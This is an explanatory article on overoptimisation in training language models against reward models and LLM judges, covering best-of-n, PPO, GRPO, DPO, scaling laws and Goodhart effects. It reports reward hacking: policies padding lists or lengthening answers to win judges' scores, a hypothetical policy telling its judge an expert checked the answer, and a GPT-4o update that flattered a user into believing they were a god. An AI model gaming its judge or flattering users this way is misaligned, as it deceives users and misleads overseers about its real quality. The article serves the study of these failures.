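# Overoptimisation against reward models and LLM judges, and how the choice of judge affects it

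## Policies, judges and the gap between a score and true quality

Overoptimisation is a failure in the training of AI systems, in which a measured score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. Language models are prone to it because most of what people want from an answer, such as a clear explanation or sound advice, can't be checked by a simple program the way a sum can. Developers therefore use a second model to score answers and train the first model to score well. Because the second model makes mistakes, training tends to favour answers that it overrates.

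The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one from that distribution. The policy is the whole distribution, and training moves probability from some answers to others. A judge is any model that scores answers. It may be a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers and outputs only a number, or an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model given instructions to grade.

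### Reward models

Human judgements of which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Usually, a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Developers collect many such picks, copy the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network until the numbers predict the picks.

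The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Fitting minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so the scores change more when the prediction is wrong.

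Only the difference between the two scores matters in this formula. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the absolute value has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. You therefore can't tell from a 5 on one prompt and a 3 on another which answer is better. Before plotting such scores, you have to choose a zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged 0.

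### LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the second kind of judge its usual name and described the main ways to use one. In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a few lines of reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise grading picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict was consistent only 65% of the time, and the other two judges they tried, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, were less consistent.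 Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agreed.

A reference-free judge sees only the question and the answer, so it has to work out what is right without a reference answer to compare with. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right is its false-positive rate. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Prompting it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked them directly, but seeing the wrong answer misled it. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but reference-free grading was still weaker than grading with a reference two years later, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in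 a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025).

The last choice is whether to give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some rubrics put all the criteria in a single prompt, while others split them across prompts. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge prompt contains one criterion and instructions to ignore everything else, including length and formatting unless the criterion concerns them. A tie gives each answer half a point. These options can be combined freely, so a judge can be pairwise, reference-free and rubric-guided at once. An ordinary reward model has fewer settings. It is trained on pairs of answers, but in use it takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number, without giving reasons.

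Large developers now routinely train on such judgments. Agnihotri and Kapoor report in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4 has no separate scalar reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and that the policy itself grades answers against rubrics. Kimi K2 critiques its own answers in pairwise comparisons, and for Kimi K3 a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that GLM-5's developers set criteria such as expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues for chat and role-play data. The survey also warns that developers only partly document these practices, so they are probably more widespread than published accounts show. For maths and code tasks with an answer key or unit tests, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead.

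### Ways of pushing the score up

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n, which involves no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score from the judge.

To say how much pressure, researchers need a measure of how far the outcome has moved from the starting policy. They use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Take an answer from the new policy π, divide its probability under π by its probability under the starting policy π₀, take the natural logarithm, and average over many answers:

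KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The divergence is measured in nats and is 0 for identical policies. At 2 nats, a typical answer from the new policy is about seven times as probable as it was under the old one. For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method but is a poor way to compare different methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score.

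Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the algorithm makes that answer more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. A policy that moves far from its starting point ends up writing text unlike anything in the judge's training data, so developers usually maximise r − β·KL, where r is the judge's score, KL measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

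The algorithms differ mainly in how they define "better than expected". PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the score, and uses that prediction as the baseline. PPO also clips each update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, moving it further does not improve the objective (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

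GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. The policy writes a whole group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and each answer's reward becomes

(its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

With four answers that score 3, 5, 5 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation 1.41, so GRPO works with −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model may add to every answer on a prompt, so GRPO suits such models well. However, dividing by the standard deviation gives a judge's slight preferences as much weight as its strong ones. Scores of 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 produce exactly the same four numbers, even though the judge can barely tell the answers apart. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a variant that leaves out the division. *Reinforcement Learning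 from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually needs more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's reward depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model or a sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective r − β·KL. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy π₀ by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this formula shows that every policy π implies a reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to labelled pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, with most weight on pairs that the implied reward still ranks the wrong way round. If an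 LLM judge picks the winner of each pair, DPO fits the policy to that judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

### Three kinds of score, and Goodhart's law

LLM judges can give an answer a higher rating for padding that doesn't improve it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. An answer with five points now had ten, but a reader would gain nothing from the repetition and might lose a little time. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version above the original 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

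True quality is how well an answer serves its purpose, and by that measure the padded list is no better than the plain one. The proxy score is the score from the judge used in training, and it rose on two of these judges. Nobody can measure true quality directly. Asking people is slow and expensive, and the differences are often small, so each point on a curve takes many human verdicts. Experiments therefore use a stand-in, whose score is called the gold score. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large one to compute the gold score. In maths, the answer key can be the stand-in. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy with a reference-free judge and evaluated it only against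 reference answers.

A gold score can itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the gap between the small model and the large one, but not the gap between the large one and what people really want. Human labels don't fully match what people want either, as Gao and colleagues illustrate with a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

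The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert gives the 1984 wording in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback. It states that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. The later, popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert's main example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. Its training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, though some expert testers thought it felt off. In use, it flattered people to the point of endorsing one user's belief that they were a god.

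Writers use several terms related to this law inconsistently. Overoptimisation is optimising a proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or falls, so it describes the course of a whole run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that more proxy reward lower the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by doing the task better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it as a systematic shift towards answers that maximise the proxy while true quality degrades, which nearly merges the two terms. They are worth keeping apart because reward hacking can occur before overoptimisation, as when a policy gains score by padding its lists while its answers still improve overall.

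Overoptimisation differs from both noise and overfitting. An LLM judge that gives an essay 6 on one run and 7 on the next is noisy, and averaging several runs removes most of that noise. Averaging does not correct a judge that rewards repetition, and a policy can learn to repeat itself on every prompt. An overfitted model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh ones by the same measure. In overoptimisation, the measure itself is at fault. Lambert points out that an overoptimised policy does get better at scoring well with the reward model, on fresh prompts as well.

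### Roles and relations

The same model can be the policy or write training data for another model. It can also be the training judge, whose score the policy is trained to raise, or the evaluation judge, which scores the policy afterwards. Gehrmann argues that the two kinds of judging are fundamentally the same task, though researchers treat them as separate subjects. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either literature go to the other. Gehrmann recommends that the two share methods but stay distinct, because an evaluation that is also used as a training target is subject to Goodhart's law.

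Relations between models matter because related models may share preferences and errors, and a judge may favour its own outputs (self-preference). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relations between a data-writing model and a judge into three types. The same types can describe any two of the roles, and a fourth covers models with none of these relations.

| Relation | What it means | Example |
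| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | One model fills both roles | DeepSeek-V4 grading its own answers |
| Derived | One model is a fine-tuned version of the other, or learned from its outputs | A small model trained on GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as judge |
| Same family | Shared architecture and largely shared training data | Two sizes or versions of GPT |
| Unrelated | None of the above | GPT-4o writing the data, Gemini 1.5 judging |

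In training with a reward model, the policy and the reward model are usually closely related, since the standard recipe starts both as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the policy, the small reward models and the gold reward model all derive from GPT-3, and they list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real use. It is hard to establish that a judge and a policy are unrelated because, as Li and colleagues note, most developers do not disclose their training data. Someone who picks an evaluation judge from a different company may still have picked one that was trained on the policy's outputs, or on outputs from the same teacher model.

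## How true quality rises and then falls as the score is pushed up

A policy trained against an imperfect judge usually improves at first, because much of what raises the score also makes the answers better. Practitioners need to know how far training can go before those gains run out. Before 2022, researchers had often seen quality fall with further training but had seldom measured the decline carefully, because human comparisons cost too much. Gao and colleagues could measure it because their gold scores came from a reward model instead of people. Most later work fits, extends or tries to explain their curves.

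### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues took their prompts and set-up from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. In each of the 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as the better answer, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human ones. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. Most runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

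One of their sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", judged by a small proxy with 12 million parameters. Out of ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30, it picked a sentence about stirring liquids, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.65 but lowered the gold score to −0.15. The top answer out of 100 was a tornado (gold score −0.34), out of 3,000 a bore hole (0.27) and out of 30,000 a pothole (0.55). The gold score jumps about like this on a single question, and it rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

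### Two formulas and where they peak

The averages fit simple formulas if you measure distance from the starting policy by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n the gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

R is 0 at the starting policy. The constant α controls the initial rise, and β controls how quickly the gains shrink. Both come from fitting the data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models.

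The square root has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose the scores of a policy's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and optimisation shifts the whole curve up by s. The KL divergence between the two curves is s²/2, so s = √(2·KL), and moving the curve twice as far takes four times as much divergence. As long as quality rises in step with the score, it also grows in proportion to √KL. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) prove a more general version that doesn't need a bell curve. For a small divergence, the gain in quality is approximately A·√KL + B·KL, which has the same two terms as the best-of-n formula. A is √2 times the covariance between score and quality, divided by the standard deviation of the score. B can be positive or negative. A negative B means that the gains are starting to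 level off, but Choi and colleagues warn against reading it as a forecast of decline.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance.

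Best-of-n also loses its gain sooner, relative to its peak distance, than reinforcement learning does. At twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. These ratios hold whatever the constants in the formulas are. However, the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without that defect, and one of them, with log(1 + d), predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse.

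Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, but no formula they tried fitted it satisfactorily. Its curve has no bend where the gold score peaks, so someone who watches only the proxy score can't tell when the peak has passed.

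### A worked example

For best-of-n with illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, where it reaches 1/0.8 = 1.25. The KL divergence at the peak is 2.5² = 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
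| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sampling 16 answers per prompt gives about four fifths of the possible gain. Going from 100 answers to 1,400 raises the gold score by only 0.07, and going on to 60,000 lowers it by 0.09. It would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With these constants, best-of-n is hard to overdo by much, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

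*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers you draw, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the same answer rarely turns up twice among the n, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no questions.

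### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. In the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues attribute the α term mainly to noise in the proxy and the β term mainly to its failures on answers unlike its training data.

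More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many distinct comparisons gave a substantially higher one. Weak evidence also suggests that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data.

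Gao and colleagues were surprised that a larger policy didn't exploit the proxy sooner. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only two sizes, and later results are less reassuring. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. This comparison uses training steps rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, but a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps would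 train the largest model past its peak.

The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run. If a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd·log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that the constants α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues deduced this result but did not test it.

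### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. (Its strength is also written β, unrelated to the β in the formulas for the gold score.) Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty strengths. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower divergence, with the same gold score as an unpenalised run at that divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, which means ending a run before it has finished improving on its own objective. It could keep a policy from passing the peak in gold score but could not raise that peak. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

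*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains the same objection in general form: a KL limit shrinks the set of policies training can reach, but training still maximises the same faulty score within that set.

A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues varied its strength fifty-fold in online DPO, a version of DPO in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and the judge picks the winners. They rated the policies on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. The best gold rating was about 378 with the strongest penalty and at least 1,122 with the weakest. Between those extremes, the rating did not always rise as the penalty weakened, but no penalty was weak enough to do harm. These runs were apparently still on the rising side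 of the curve, where a stronger penalty only lowers quality.

Under an ordinary penalty, true quality may level off without falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies from two model families for 600 steps, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The proxy score climbed throughout, while the gold score rose and then levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. In one run, that share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Yet the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

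Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. In single runs with other settings, true quality fell by 0.067 with a penalty one-fifth as strong and by at most 0.007 with stronger penalties. The direction fits their explanation, but the evidence is weak because 0.067 is within the range of falls in the main runs. A plateau is still a problem because the policy keeps changing in ways that raise the judge's score without improving true quality, which makes the training score look like progress.

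The evidence suggests that no single number of nats is safe for every model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which used the Pythia family of open research models, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at a divergence that did no immediate harm to the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, or 14 fewer correct answers. The logged divergence was still below 0.01. GRPO training software often logs the average divergence per token, and an answer can have hundreds of tokens, so that figure may not be comparable with the nats in Gao and colleagues' curves. Even so, someone monitoring it would have seen no cause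 for alarm. After the full run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows training and that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. They warn that leaving it out is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or an LLM judge. Early stopping is possible in either case, but it needs a measure of quality other than the training judge, because the training score doesn't show when to stop.

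### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO also suffers from overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which fit the policy to the same labelled pairs with different loss functions, and tried each method at seven strengths of regularisation. In place of a gold score, they used the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the reference summary from the dataset.

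With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Where regularisation was weak, the best result often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. The win rate fell less with IPO than with the other two methods, and at the largest size it fell little or not at all.

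The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right. Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the usual training statistics could predict the decline. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relation to either the training loss or how accurately the policy's implied reward ranked labelled pairs.

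Their explanation is that the labelled pairs leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the first is labelled better than the second once and worse once. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy treats those two answers alike. The policy can do this by giving each of them half the probability, but also by giving nearly all the probability to the third answer, which no labeller saw. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability to unseen ones without raising the loss. In a toy problem with a single labelled pair, all three methods moved probability to unseen answers.

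### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Optimising harder improves true quality while K is below log M. Beyond that point, the data are the limiting factor, and further optimisation has no reliable information to use.

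They prove that no policy can do better than this in a simplified model, where each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proof gives two upper limits on the gain, one of which comes from the divergence. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, so the reward of the answer it picks follows the bell curve. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain of any policy within K nats of the starting policy to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive number t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the same gain as the shifted bell curve.

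The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which only a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer. So even with perfect use of the labels, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM known answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings apply, so the gain can't exceed the lower one.

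Aouad and colleagues show that the upper limits are not far too high by constructing a dataset that comes close to them. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking of those answers. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Random errors in the labels, of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes, do not change the form of the law.

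Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and these were paired to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were error-free, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them were wrong. The results were nearly the same when they replaced best-of-n with reweighting the answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

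The fits clearly rule out a gain proportional to M or to its square root, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that could easily be chance, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of errors. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset gave the proxy one update and the largest gave it 500. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from longer training.

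The rule for planning a run is that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, whatever p is. The budget itself is harder to set because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if every answer in the data is informative about every prompt, and 5.7 nats if only one in a thousand is. In best-of-n, those budgets correspond to drawing several hundred thousand answers and about 800. The published fits are for the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for K only indirectly. The law also describes a ceiling that flattens, and doesn't predict how far true quality will fall if a policy continues past the limit.

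### What a synthetic gold score leaves untested

All these curves depend on the model or judge that supplies the gold score. In the sponge riddle, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so best-of-30,000, which chose the pothole, seemed to have recovered from its earlier mistakes and found the best answer so far. Most people would mark that answer wrong. When a proxy and a gold model share a preference like this, the curve shows the mistake as an improvement, and true quality may peak earlier than the curve does.

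The gold model also has to score answers that look less and less like its training data. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. That is weak evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one run, 94% of the stories sampled from the highest-rated point in training opened with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably have rated the policy lower, but the gold judge compared only two stories at a time. Wang and colleagues checked their gold score more carefully, using LLM judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with it on about 86% of 444 pairs.

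Existing tests against human ratings cover only the beginning of the curve. Choi and colleagues used datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted how average human ratings of the rest would change as they gave more weight to high-scoring items. The predictions were more accurate with both terms than with A alone. But they only checked divergences up to 0.10 nats, and by the usual formula, even picking the higher-scoring of two answers moves a policy by 0.19 nats. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half of what the idealised reweighting gave at the same divergence, and they measured that gain with a reward model rather than human ratings.

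Random label noise is also a poor substitute for human judgement. Aouad and colleagues flipped labels at random, mostly where two answers were close in quality. Such errors average out as the data grow, whereas a proxy trained on more human comparisons would learn people's shared weakness for confident or flattering answers more thoroughly. They propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next, since all their results come from selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed policy.

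## Why selecting on an imperfect score can lower true quality

A judge can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still be poor at picking the best of a thousand. The top-scoring answer is probably good, but the judge probably overrates it too, and harder optimisation increases the overrating. Whether true quality then grows more slowly, levels off or falls depends on the kind of errors the judge makes.

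### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. One of them, the regressional effect, comes from noise. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, best-of-n tends to pick answers that got lucky scores.

The extremal effect appears when optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the link between score and true quality held. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and then overrate answers far longer than any in that data. They had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this effect to extrapolating a trend and describes it as harder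 to anticipate than noise because the change in behaviour can be sharp.

The causal effect arises when the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge that scores by length works well on ordinary answers. But making answers longer without adding information raises only the score. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions, not for selection among existing cases. By that distinction, reinforcement learning is more exposed to the effect than best-of-n, because it changes how the policy writes.

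The adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, a policy might learn to tell the judge that an expert has already checked the answer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

### Independent bell-curve noise never causes a decline

The regressional effect is the only one of the four with a simple formula. Suppose the score S is true quality X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent, follow bell curves and average 0. Find the number k for which X − kS is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of X and S is Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z), so k is the first divided by the second. For bell curves, uncorrelated means independent, so X − kS averages 0 whatever the score. Therefore

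E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances the factor is one half, so an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. If X and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. With 1,000 answers, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect judge would select answers with an average quality of 2.51 from 100 and 3.24 from 1,000. The noise removes 29% of the gain in both cases, but the gain still grows with the number of answers.

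The factor is always positive, so this kind of noise can make quality rise less than a developer expects but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues point out that the decline in their gold scores must therefore have another cause, either noise with a different distribution or another Goodhart effect.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional effect the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to shrink each score. Shrinking corrects the estimates of quality but often doesn't change which answer is selected. If every score is halved, for example, the same answer still ranks first. Shrinking therefore improves the selection only if the judge's scores are noisier for some answers than for others.

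### Rare, very large errors

Noise can cause a decline in true quality if it occasionally produces enormous errors. Suppose quality again has a standard deviation of 1, and a judge scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points, whatever its quality.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that at least one has a bonus | Average quality of the pick |
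| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

At n = 10,000, the size of the bonus almost entirely determines which answer the judge picks, and that answer is no better than a random one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

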